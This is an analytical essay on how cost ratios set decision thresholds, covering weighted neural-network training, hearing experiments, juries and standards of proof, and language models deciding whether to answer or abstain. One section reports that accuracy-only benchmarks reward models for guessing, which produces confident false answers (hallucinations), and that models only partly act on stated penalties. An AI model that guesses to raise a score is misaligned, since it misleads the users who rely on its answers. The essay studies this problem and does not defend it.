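In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if the weights are applied during training or after it when models learn imperfectly. Engineers commonly assume that training a model on the user's standard will make it do better by that standard, because the user's priorities can then influence what it learns. Autor and colleagues call this the "aligned learning premise" and found that it failed in both applications they tried.

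Their main example is a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so $c$ is 1/99 and the threshold is 1%. The number is an illustration. Autor and colleagues add that engineers might also use such a weight to compensate for the rarity of pneumonia in the training data. (They write that a 99-to-1 loss should lead the machine to produce false positives 99 times as often as false negatives. This confuses the cost ratio with the error ratio, but the experiments do not depend on it.)

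The X-ray task used 91,324 images, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. Autor and colleagues ran it four times with the 99-to-1 weight on a different disease each time, and once with every class weighted by the inverse of its frequency. The other application used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. For each collection, they put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class for the network, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

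They compared two ways of using the weights. In weighted training, they put the weights into the log loss from the start. In "ex post weighting", they trained the network on the ordinary log loss and then converted its probabilities with the formula above. They judged both by the weighted loss on separate test images. Weighted training is designed to minimise this loss, so one would expect it to do better. Because training involves some randomness, they trained each network five times and averaged the results.

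| Emphasised class | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Classification utility: weights in training | Classification utility: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
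| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven comparisons. The reduction was 7% for pneumonia, 27% for cats and 1.4% for infiltration. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with the weights applied afterwards had a lower loss than the best of the five with weighted training.

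The weighted loss measures the quality of the probabilities, whereas classification utility measures the decisions. It gives credit for each correct classification, and 99 times as much for the emphasised class. The differences in utility were smaller. It rose by 6% for pneumonia and was unchanged to three decimal places for cardiomegaly and infiltration. The 27% improvement for cats had almost no effect on decisions, because the network was already classifying nearly all the photographs correctly.

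Even the pneumonia result rests on few cases. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training images. If the share was the same in the test images, only about 55 of the more than 18,000 showed pneumonia, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single images of a rare class. Each figure in the table also comes from the point in training where the run did best on the test images, and an engineer could not use those images to decide when to stop. This matters less when comparing the two methods on pneumonia, because applying the weights afterwards beat the weighted loss at the end of every pass through the training images.

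The weights still had to be applied, either during training or afterward by adjusting the network's probabilities. When Autor and colleagues did neither, the pneumonia network did significantly worse on the weighted measures than the one trained with weights.

All of these tasks have more than two classes. In an earlier study, Caplin, Martin and Marx treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found differences that were statistically significant but economically small. Autor and colleagues infer that the problem grows as tasks become more complex. For an office that only flags or pays, the safer reading is that building in the weights probably does little harm, and there is no sign that it does any good. Autor and colleagues published their results as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and the Bureau circulates such papers without peer review.

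### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results by separating two effects of the cost function. It determines what the network should report for an image with a given probability of pneumonia, and adding weights sets this correctly. It also influences how well the network learns to tell images apart. Training makes small changes to the network's parameters that reduce the loss, so the network is unlikely to learn a distinction that hardly affects the loss.

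With 99-to-1 weights, the network should report 0.92 for an image whose true probability of pneumonia is 0.10, and 0.99 for one whose true probability is 0.50. The two reports are nearly the same, so telling these images apart brings little benefit.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and half have a 50% chance, but the network cannot yet distinguish them, so it gives them all a 30% chance. Learning the difference reduces the ordinary log loss by 0.102 per patient. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled to add up to 2 as two weights of 1 would, the reduction is 0.0077, about a thirteenth as much. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the network could reduce its loss to zero by reporting pneumonia for everybody, and it would learn nothing about X-rays from training.

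The results fit this explanation but do not rule out others, and noise could also have contributed. The X-ray network trained on 16 images at a time, so only about one batch in 21 would have contained a case of pneumonia. In those batches, a single image with a very large weight would have dominated the update. Such noise is a less likely explanation for the cat results, since a batch of 512 photographs would have contained about 51 cats.

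### Gans's separation result

In a theoretical reply, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) asks when it is best to train without weights and apply them afterwards for *any* cost ratio, including ones nobody had in mind during training.

In this model, training produces a set of probabilities whose average equals the base rate. If 20% of benefits claims are fraudulent, a system that has learned nothing gives every claim a 20% chance of fraud, while one that has learned a lot gives some claims a probability close to 0 and others close to 1. Spreading the probabilities out reduces the expected loss but adds a cost, which represents limited data, limited computing power and the penalties that engineers add to keep models simple. Training stops when further spreading would add more to this cost than it would take off the expected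 loss.

If the weights reduce the benefit of spreading the probabilities out but leave its cost unchanged, the probabilities will end up closer to the base rate. Suppose training without weights sorts 1,000 claims into 200 with an 88% chance of fraud and 800 with a 3% chance. At $c = 5$, the office should flag the 200, for an expected cost of 144 units. Suppose weighted training separates the claims less well, so that after the office corrects the distortion in the reports, the two groups have probabilities of 80% and 5%. Neither group reaches the 83% threshold for flagging, so the office pays every claim, at an expected cost of 200 units. Lowering the threshold to flag the 80% group would raise the cost to 240.

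Gans proves that losing information in this way never benefits someone who uses the probabilities correctly. Training without weights is therefore at least as good, whatever the user's cost ratio. The main proof covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that the possible results of training can be ranked from less to more informative. That assumption would fail if weighted training made a model better at spotting one kind of fraud but worse at spotting another.

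The result also depends on the scale of the weights. Weights of 99 and 1 have the same ratio as weights of 1 and 1/99 and lead to the same reports. But Gans shows that a weighted log loss reduces the value of information at every probability only if neither weight is above 1. With weights of 1 and 1/99, no error counts for more than it did without weights and most count for much less, so learning becomes less worthwhile. With weights of 99 and 1, Gans's formula gives the opposite result, and built-in weights could lead to more learning.

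This weakens the theorem as an explanation of the experiments. Autor and colleagues scaled their CIFAR-10 weights to add up to 10, which gives cats a weight of about 9.2 and every other class about 0.09. The cat weight is well above 1, so Gans's condition does not hold, yet weighted training still did worse. Autor and colleagues also doubt that scaling up all the weights would help, because engineers would offset it by taking smaller training steps. Gans replies that the scale matters whenever something else, such as a penalty on complexity, stays fixed.

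Gans's formula also implies that 99-to-1 weights adding up to 2 make small distinctions worth less than they would be without weights when the probability of pneumonia is above 1%, and more when it is below. A doctor who accepts the 99-to-1 ratio would act on any probability above 1%, so confusing a 10% chance with a 50% chance does no harm in this decision. This may partly explain why the experiments found larger effects on probabilities than on decisions. Losing the distinctions above 1% would matter more to a doctor with a different cost ratio, or if learning them also helps a network to recognise cases close to 1%.

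Gans presents no new experiments but suggests a test. After calibration, the probabilities from weighted training should be less spread out than those from unweighted training. If neither set is consistently more spread out, the explanation is wrong for that model. An outsider could run this test with only the two sets of scores and the outcomes.

Keeping weights out of training makes most sense when priorities are likely to change. Gans gives the example of a filter that decides whether to show a user a language model's answer. Its developer can train the filter to estimate the probability that an answer is acceptable, then tighten or relax the policy by moving the threshold. Autor and colleagues point to a similar finding in fairness research, which favours training a model without constraints and making any adjustments for particular groups afterwards.

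### Users who cannot apply the threshold

All of this assumes that somebody applies the right threshold at the end. Suppose the office gives its clerks calibrated probabilities, and they flag every claim above 50% because that seems natural. They will flag claims that are 57% likely to be fraudulent as well as those that are 91% likely, and the cost at $c = 5$ will be 260 units instead of 150. If the weights were built in, the clerks would see 21% and 67% for these claims, and the same 50% rule would correctly flag only the second group. Built-in weights would therefore be better for the office as long as the poorer learning added less than 110 units to the cost.

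Gans analyses a related problem, in which people find detailed probabilities tiring to use. A user can either ignore the model and act on the base rate, or study its output, which takes more effort the more information it contains. Built-in weights are then better if the effort they save is worth more than the information they lose. They can also be better if users would ignore the more informative model.

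Gans cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that people struggle with probabilities. Radiologists in the study received probability assessments from an AI system that they knew was well calibrated, but many of them overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements. The combination did so badly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The study shows that good probabilities do not guarantee good decisions, but it doesn't establish that the radiologists would have done better with a model that had the weights built in, since they might have overridden that model too.

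Gans's argument for built-in weights also requires that nobody can simplify the output after training, but somebody in the benefits office usually can. The office could train the model without weights, have its software apply the 83% threshold, and show the clerk only the word "flag" or "pay".

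## Telling people and language models what their errors cost

An office that controls its software can apply a cost ratio by moving a decision threshold or weighting errors in training. Nobody can do either to a juror, and most people who use a commercial language model can only type instructions to it. But it is still possible to tell a juror or a model what the costs are and see whether its decisions change.

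Stating the costs can fail because the decision-maker uses the wrong threshold or because it applies the right threshold to a poor estimate of the probability. Suppose a clerk is told that $c = 5$ but keeps flagging honest claims. Someone who sees only the flags cannot tell whether the clerk is ignoring the 83% threshold or thinks those claims are 90% likely to be fraudulent.

### People paid by a table of costs

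In a classic hearing experiment, a listener hears a burst of noise and says whether it also contained a faint tone. A table of payoffs sets what the listener gains or loses for each kind of right and wrong answer. David Green and John Swets described this method in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Listeners moved along the ROC curve when the payoffs changed, but they tended to avoid extreme settings even when the payoffs favored them.

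To say how far they should have moved, we need a model of the evidence. Signal detection theory assumes that each trial gives the listener an amount of evidence that varies randomly but is higher on average when there is a tone. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called $d'$. The listener answers "yes" when the evidence is above some criterion $k$, which we can measure from the midpoint between the averages. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the criterion that earns the most as

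$$k = \frac{\ln \beta}{d'},$$

where $\beta$ is the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach. This is the same quantity as the required slope of the ROC curve, $c(1-b)/b$. If half the trials contain a tone, $\beta$ is simply $c$. With $d' = 1$ and false alarms three times as costly as misses, the listener should move the criterion from 0 to 1.10.

People generally shift their decision criterion in the right direction, but not far enough. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports that in all five of its conditions, each with about 200 people, the criterion shifted reliably but fell short of the position that would have earned the most. Two of the conditions varied the rewards, and two varied what people expected to see.

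Psychologists disagree about the reason. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reviews several explanations from memory experiments, in which people judge whether they have seen an item before. People may misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or how similar the old and new items are. They may also use a simpler rule, such as guessing how strong the strongest and weakest memories in the test will be and setting the criterion somewhere in between. This rule makes no direct use of the payoffs.

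Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed in 1998 that people want to be right as well as to earn money. The two aims conflict when the costs are unequal. In our example, a listener at the neutral criterion is wrong on 31% of trials, and one at the most profitable criterion is wrong on 39%. Someone who dislikes being wrong will settle somewhere in between. If the payoffs are equal and only the base rates differ, the most profitable criterion is also the most accurate, so the two aims don't conflict. Maddox and Bohil found that people came closer to the most profitable criterion when the base rates were unequal than when the payoffs were.

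People may also stop early because moving the criterion further saves them little. Over 100 trials, half of them with a tone, our listener's errors cost 61.7 units at the neutral criterion, 48.0 halfway to the best criterion, and 44.5 at the best criterion. The first half of the shift therefore brings about 80% of the saving. The remaining 3.5 units would be hard to notice in the kind of experiment that *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* considers, where people learn about the payoffs only from the rewards they receive.

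An overseer might try to correct for the shortfall by exaggerating the costs. If people always moved half as far as they should, announcing $c = 9$ would produce the behaviour appropriate to $c = 3$, because $\ln 9$ is twice $\ln 3$. But the size of the shift differed among the five conditions above, so the overseer would have to measure the shortfall for each task. Exaggeration would also stop working on anyone who found out the true costs.

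### Jurors and the standard of proof

Courts tell jurors the standard of proof but not the cost ratio behind it. In 1985 the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested whether jurors would follow the standard better if it were stated as a number. They gave mock jurors civil cases to decide by "preponderance of the evidence", "clear and convincing evidence" or "beyond a reasonable doubt". Some jurors received the usual legal definition of their standard, and others received the corresponding probability of 51%, 71% or 91%.

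When the standards were stated as percentages, stricter ones led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff, as the law intends. The legal definitions did not have this effect. The three percentages correspond to cost ratios of about 1, 2.4 and 10, and the strictest almost exactly matches Blackstone's ratio read as a cost ratio.

Jurors also bring their own views about the two errors. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free, and about 74% of those who choose say that convicting the innocent is worse. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, point out that this question doesn't let people answer that the errors are equally bad. When they added that option and asked more than 12,000 Americans across seven studies, 61% chose it, 25% said that convicting an innocent person does more harm, and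 14% said that failing to convict a guilty one does.

People might answer "equally bad" to avoid a hard question, so Garrett and Mitchell tried other wordings. When they offered five answers instead of three, 63% still chose equality. They also asked people to divide 100 mistaken verdicts a year between false convictions and false acquittals. The average answer was 39 false convictions and 61 false acquittals, but the most common was 50 of each. (These answers are error ratios, not cost ratios.) On average, people would pay about $69 a year more in tax to reduce false convictions than to reduce false acquittals, although most offered the same amount for both or nothing at all. The public may lean slightly towards Blackstone, but by much less than ten to one.

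Mock jurors' verdicts tended to differ with which error they thought was worse. In one study, those more worried about false acquittals convicted 58% of the time, while those more worried about false convictions convicted 25% of the time on the same evidence. Across the studies, people who rated the errors as equally bad fell between the two groups and were easier for the prosecution to persuade than the minority who agreed with Blackstone. The mock jurors did not deliberate, and Garrett and Mitchell acknowledge that such differences matter mainly when the evidence is ambiguous.

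The decision rule predicts that the groups will have different thresholds, and in one data set they did. People worried about false acquittals voted to convict once they thought guilt was 71% likely, while people worried about false convictions waited until 81%. However, anyone who thinks a false acquittal is the worse error has a cost ratio below 1 and should have a threshold below 50%. A threshold of 71% implies $c = 2.4$. The instruction about reasonable doubt may have raised these jurors' thresholds, or they may never have meant to apply their survey answer as a cost ratio.

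In another data set, all the groups had a threshold of about 80% but differed in how strong they found the prosecution's case. The jurors' concern about one error seems to have influenced how they read the evidence, although the decision rule treats the two as separate. Trust in the police could also explain both. A judge who specified a threshold of 91% would not correct this, because a juror can apply that threshold faithfully and still convict on an inflated probability of guilt.

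Garrett and Mitchell conclude that a numerical standard would probably have little effect on outcomes, and they would prefer that courts screen prosecution cases and evidence more strictly before trial. Kagehiro and Stanton's results suggest that they are too pessimistic about the numerical standard, because it can make the average juror stricter even if jurors still disagree about how likely the defendant is to be guilty.

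### Why a test can reward guessing

A language model faces a similar choice when asked a factual question. It can answer or abstain by replying "I don't know". A wrong answer is a false positive here, and abstaining when its answer would have been right is a false negative.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than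 abstaining. Because these tests penalize a wrong answer no more than an abstention, the cost ratio and the threshold are both 0.

They examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

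This proves that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not that it is the main reason models guess, since that also depends on how strongly developers select for these scores.

The proposed remedy is to include the scoring rule in the question. The model is instructed to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This penalty is the cost ratio $c$ that corresponds to the threshold $t$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - (1-p)c$, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$.

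| Confidence target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer ($c$) | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer when $t = 0.75$ and abstain when $t = 0.9$. The penalty has to match the threshold. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3, which lowers the break-even point to 67%. A model that was 70% sure would then gain by answering, despite the instruction to answer only above 75%.

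The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent rule in which an abstention earns $t$ points and a wrong answer earns nothing. Under either rule, a single model can do well at every threshold if it uses the given threshold to decide when to abstain.

### Whether models act on the stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025. The table gives each model's average score when a wrong answer loses one point. A model that always abstained would score 0.

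| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped, and the models abstained more as $t$ rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. It could equally mean that the models had reasonable estimates but did not apply the threshold to them. A model's negative score at a penalty of 3 shows only that fewer than 75% of its answers were right.

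The consistency check in the last column is a wrapper that has the model answer twice, judge whether the answers agree, and abstain if they do not. The check added about as much to GPT-5's score as stating the rule had.

Results from other tests differ on how much a stated threshold or penalty matters. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that abstention rose with the threshold in both GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google. But with the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases, 13 of which led Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate. A user who writes only one prompt can't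 know whether its wording is one that works.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science. In one version, they told the models that a wrong answer would lose 100 points, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, describes the models' response to the penalty as partial. Moon also cites RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which abstention rates barely changed with the stated penalty. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, when it should have declined only those it was almost sure to get wrong.

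Moon's own experiment is the most detailed, though it covers only small models. It tested 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three stages of their training, and a few other models with up to 32 billion. Moon stated the rule at several thresholds, with and without a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

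| Model | Extra line? | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | No | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 versions | Yes | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B (final version) | No | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
| OLMo 3 7B (final version) | Yes | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |

The extra line does not change the costs, so an evaluator who compared 20% with 91% might wrongly conclude that the models had become properly cautious. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 does change the costs, from $c = 1$ to $c = 9$, yet abstention stayed flat or fell slightly. With the extra line, the 12 versions had little room to abstain more, but Qwen3-14B had plenty, and its abstention rate rose by only about three points.

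A model that declines a question at one threshold should decline it at every higher one, unless the threshold itself changes its estimate. Moon found that without the extra line, every version broke this pattern, on about 1% of questions for the most consistent version and 40% for the least.

To test whether poor estimates were to blame, Moon supplied the probability. Each model was given a question, its own earlier answer and a statement that this answer had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, and had to either give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 with the question present, yet it hardly changed its abstentions when it had to judge its own answers. So at least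 some of these models can compare two numbers and still not do so when they answer a question.

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and had software apply the threshold to decide whether to release the answer. The software released 46% of answers at $t = 0.5$, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. This is the threshold-moving method again, and its weakness is still that it needs suitable past cases. When Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another about more obscure facts, the result at 0.75 was worse than always abstaining.

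Training a model to follow stated thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds. Both versions were easily disrupted. At 0.75, adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions the first version answered from 1% to more than 93%.

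### How people and models fall short

People in payoff experiments respond to the costs themselves, but their main fault is that they adjust too little. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested also adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. Moon's small models responded mostly to the wording around the stated cost. An overseer could partly correct for too little adjustment by overstating the costs, but that would not help with a model whose abstentions stay flat or fall as the penalty rises. Moon did not test leading models, so it would be rash to assume that they behave this way.

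Accuracy may compete with the stated costs in both people and models, but it favours different thresholds. A listener who wants to be right as often as possible behaves as if $c = 1$. Developers who select a model for its accuracy score favour one that behaves as if $c = 0$, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. This cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, since one added line made most of Moon's models abstain on nearly everything.

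Jurors differ from both because they may understand the ratio and reject it. A juror who thinks a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad has a reason to resist a 91% standard, and may do so without noticing, by finding the prosecution's witnesses a little more convincing.

Models are easier to check than jurors because an outsider can put the same question to a model at $c = 1$, 3 and 9 and see whether it ever declines at a low penalty but answers at a higher one. This doesn't require access to the model's workings or the right answers. With jurors, a researcher has to compare different groups, as Kagehiro and Stanton did, because someone who has already voted on a case cannot judge it afresh under a new standard.

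## Why a ratio of errors is not a ratio of costs

Suppose the benefits office accepts a cost ratio of 5 and applies it perfectly. It chooses setting C, where it misses 100 frauds and flags 10 honest claims, so its error ratio is 10. An inspector who expected the two ratios to match would conclude that the office was too lenient. To bring the error ratio down to 5, the office would have to send about 26% of its claims to setting B. It would then miss about 89 frauds and flag about 18 honest claims, and its errors would cost 179 units instead of 150.

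The cost ratio sets the most additional frauds the office should miss to spare one more honest claimant. At $c = 5$, that limit is five. When the office moves from B to C, it misses 40 more frauds and spares 30 honest claimants, or about 1.3 frauds per claimant, so the move is worthwhile. If it then went on to flag nobody, it would miss 10 more frauds for each additional claimant spared, which is over the limit. The error ratio instead compares total errors, including those on claims that were never close to the threshold.

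Blackstone's maxim makes sense as an exchange rate between wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions. Suppose 11 defendants each have a 10/11 chance of being guilty. Acquitting them all will, on average, free ten guilty people and spare one innocent person. Someone with $c = 10$ is indifferent between acquitting them all and convicting them all. It doesn't follow that a court should end the year with ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

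### DeKay's argument

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that convicting whenever the probability of guilt is at least 91% does not necessarily produce Blackstone's ratio of errors, although many lawyers have believed that it does.

The standard of proof is a probability that a juror applies to one defendant at a time. The right standard depends on how much worse each error is than the correct verdict. DeKay compares the values of outcomes to temperatures on a scale without an absolute zero. We can't call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, but we can call one rise in temperature twice as large as another. Similarly, a cost ratio has to compare two differences in value, while an error ratio compares two counts.

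The counts depend on the whole stream of defendants. With base rate $b$, detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the error ratio is

$$r = \frac{b\,(1-D)}{(1-b)\,F}.$$

The cost ratio affects the error ratio only through the threshold, which influences $D$ and $F$. The error ratio also depends on the base rate and on how well the jury can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. DeKay concludes that a 91% standard can lead to any error ratio, including one with more innocent people convicted than guilty people acquitted.

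Two hypothetical courts each try 1,000 defendants, of whom 875 are guilty. Jurors in both courts estimate the probability of guilt correctly and convict when it reaches 91%, but one court gets much better evidence.

| | Court with good evidence | Court with poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 900 defendants, each 95% likely to be guilty | 500 defendants, each 92% likely to be guilty |
| Acquitted | 100 defendants, each 20% likely to be guilty | 500 defendants, each 83% likely to be guilty |
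| Guilty defendants acquitted | 20 | 415 |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 45 | 40 |
| Error ratio | 0.44 | 10.4 |
| Cost of errors at $c = 10$ | 470 | 815 |

The court with poor evidence almost exactly matches Blackstone's ratio. The court with good evidence convicts two innocent people for every guilty person it acquits, yet it does far better even when one wrongful conviction counts as much as ten wrongful acquittals.

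The base rate can change $r$ just as much. If the benefits office received 800 fraudulent and 800 honest claims and kept the same detection and false-alarm rates at C, it would miss 400 frauds and flag 10 honest claims, so $r$ would be 40. But an office with $c = 5$ should not stay at C. Fraud is now more common, so the extra claims it would flag by moving to B are 84% likely to be fraudulent, just above its 83% threshold. At B it misses 240 frauds and flags 40 honest claims, so $r$ is 6, compared with 10 at the original base rate, even though the software and the cost ratio are the same.

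The two ratios can come close in the textbook case where a tone is played on half the trials and a false alarm is three times as costly as a miss. If the listener sets the criterion perfectly, the ratio of misses to false alarms is 13 when $d' = 1$, 5.4 when $d' = 2$ and 4.1 when $d' = 3$, and it approaches 3 as the listener's hearing improves further. Equating the two ratios is therefore a reasonable approximation when the evidence is excellent, though errors are then rare.

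DeKay grants that, with everything else fixed, a lower standard of proof gives a lower ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. DeKay therefore defends Justice Harlan, who had claimed only that the standard affects the balance between the two errors. Laurence Tribe and the *Harvard Law Review* had read Harlan as wanting the reasonable-doubt standard to ensure many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. Justice Douglas did treat the ten in "ten to one" as a number of people set free, in a 1957 foreword, but the ten in the Supreme Court's 1978 opinion came from a study that used it as a ratio of utilities. According to DeKay, the Court has considered both kinds of ratio but never equated them.

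Even the modest claim about direction assumes that the cases coming in stay the same. Kaplow argues in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a stricter burden of proof can increase the number of false convictions in plausible settings.

Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, calls DeKay's argument unrefuted. The argument is arithmetic, so it is hard to see how it could be refuted. A better reply would be that nobody holds the view it attacks. Epps writes in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* that no one seriously thinks it critical to aim for exactly ten false acquittals per false conviction. But some recent work on juries does treat the ratio as a target.

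### Jury size

In *Juries in flux*, Parisi and Singh (2025) interpret a state's endorsement of Blackstone's ten as a requirement that a guilty defendant's chance of acquittal be ten times an innocent defendant's chance of conviction. This is a ratio of rates, which we have to multiply by the number of guilty defendants per innocent one to get the ratio of counts, $r$.

In their model, each juror forms a slightly different impression of the same evidence and votes to convict if that impression is above the standard of proof. The jury must be unanimous, which is harder with more jurors, so adding jurors reduces both wrongful and rightful convictions. If prosecutors drop the case whenever the jury cannot agree, a larger jury lets more guilty defendants go free.

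Suppose the evidence looks strong against 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. Each juror has a 95% chance of voting to convict when the evidence looks strong and a 5% chance when it looks weak. A hung jury ends the case.

| Jury size | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants who go free | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.4% | 33.8% | 4.6 |
| 12 | 5.4% | 51.4% | 9.5 |

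If nine in ten defendants are guilty, increasing the jury from six to twelve raises the error ratio $r$ from 41 to 86, even though no juror has changed the standard of proof.

The effect in real courts is probably smaller. In this example, nearly half of the larger juries fail to agree because the jurors never discuss the case. Parisi and Singh cite research that puts the actual share at 5 to 13%. Defendants also don't usually go free after a hung jury. In the cases they cite from the late 1990s, prosecutors retried 32% before another jury, defendants pleaded guilty in 32%, and only 22% ended in dismissal.

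Their formulas also mistakenly average a juror's chance of voting to convict over all the evidence that might turn up before raising it to the power of the jury's size. This treats the jurors as if each had seen different evidence. In the example above, a juror votes to convict an innocent defendant 14% of the time on average, so the formula gives a jury of twelve a 1 in 18 billion chance of convicting one. The correct figure is 5.4%, because misleading evidence misleads most of the jury at once. With this corrected, a larger jury still raises the ratio, but by far less.

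Parisi and Singh use the model to argue that American states contradict themselves. By their count, Alaska's courts endorse a ratio of 1 and Wyoming's endorse a ratio of 100. But both states use twelve jurors for felonies and six for misdemeanours, and courts everywhere give jurors similar instructions about reasonable doubt, so the two states are unlikely to produce such different ratios. Each state is also unlikely to produce the same ratio with six jurors as with twelve.

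If the numbers are cost ratios, only half of this criticism holds. Alaska's jurors should then convict at a 50% probability of guilt and Wyoming's at 99%, so similar instructions can't be right for both. The other half fails because a state can hold that a wrongful conviction is 100 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal for both felonies and misdemeanours, without expecting juries of different sizes to produce the same error ratio. Parisi had earlier adopted this reading with Pi and other colleagues. They define reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of both errors, and interpret the ratios judges announce as estimates of those costs.

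### When poor skill looks like caution

An overseer usually has to infer the decision-maker's priorities from its errors. Suppose two radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. Both think a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so both diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 10%, but one is better at reading X-rays.

| | Patients diagnosed | False positives | False negatives | Error ratio |
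|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled radiologist | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 300 | 216 | 16 | 0.07 |

A hospital manager might conclude from the ratios that the less skilled radiologist was much more afraid of missing a case, and tell that radiologist to diagnose pneumonia in only 100 patients, as the other does. But the less skilled radiologist sees the same 28% chance of pneumonia in all 300 patients and would have to choose 100 of them at random. Missed cases would rise from 16 to 72.

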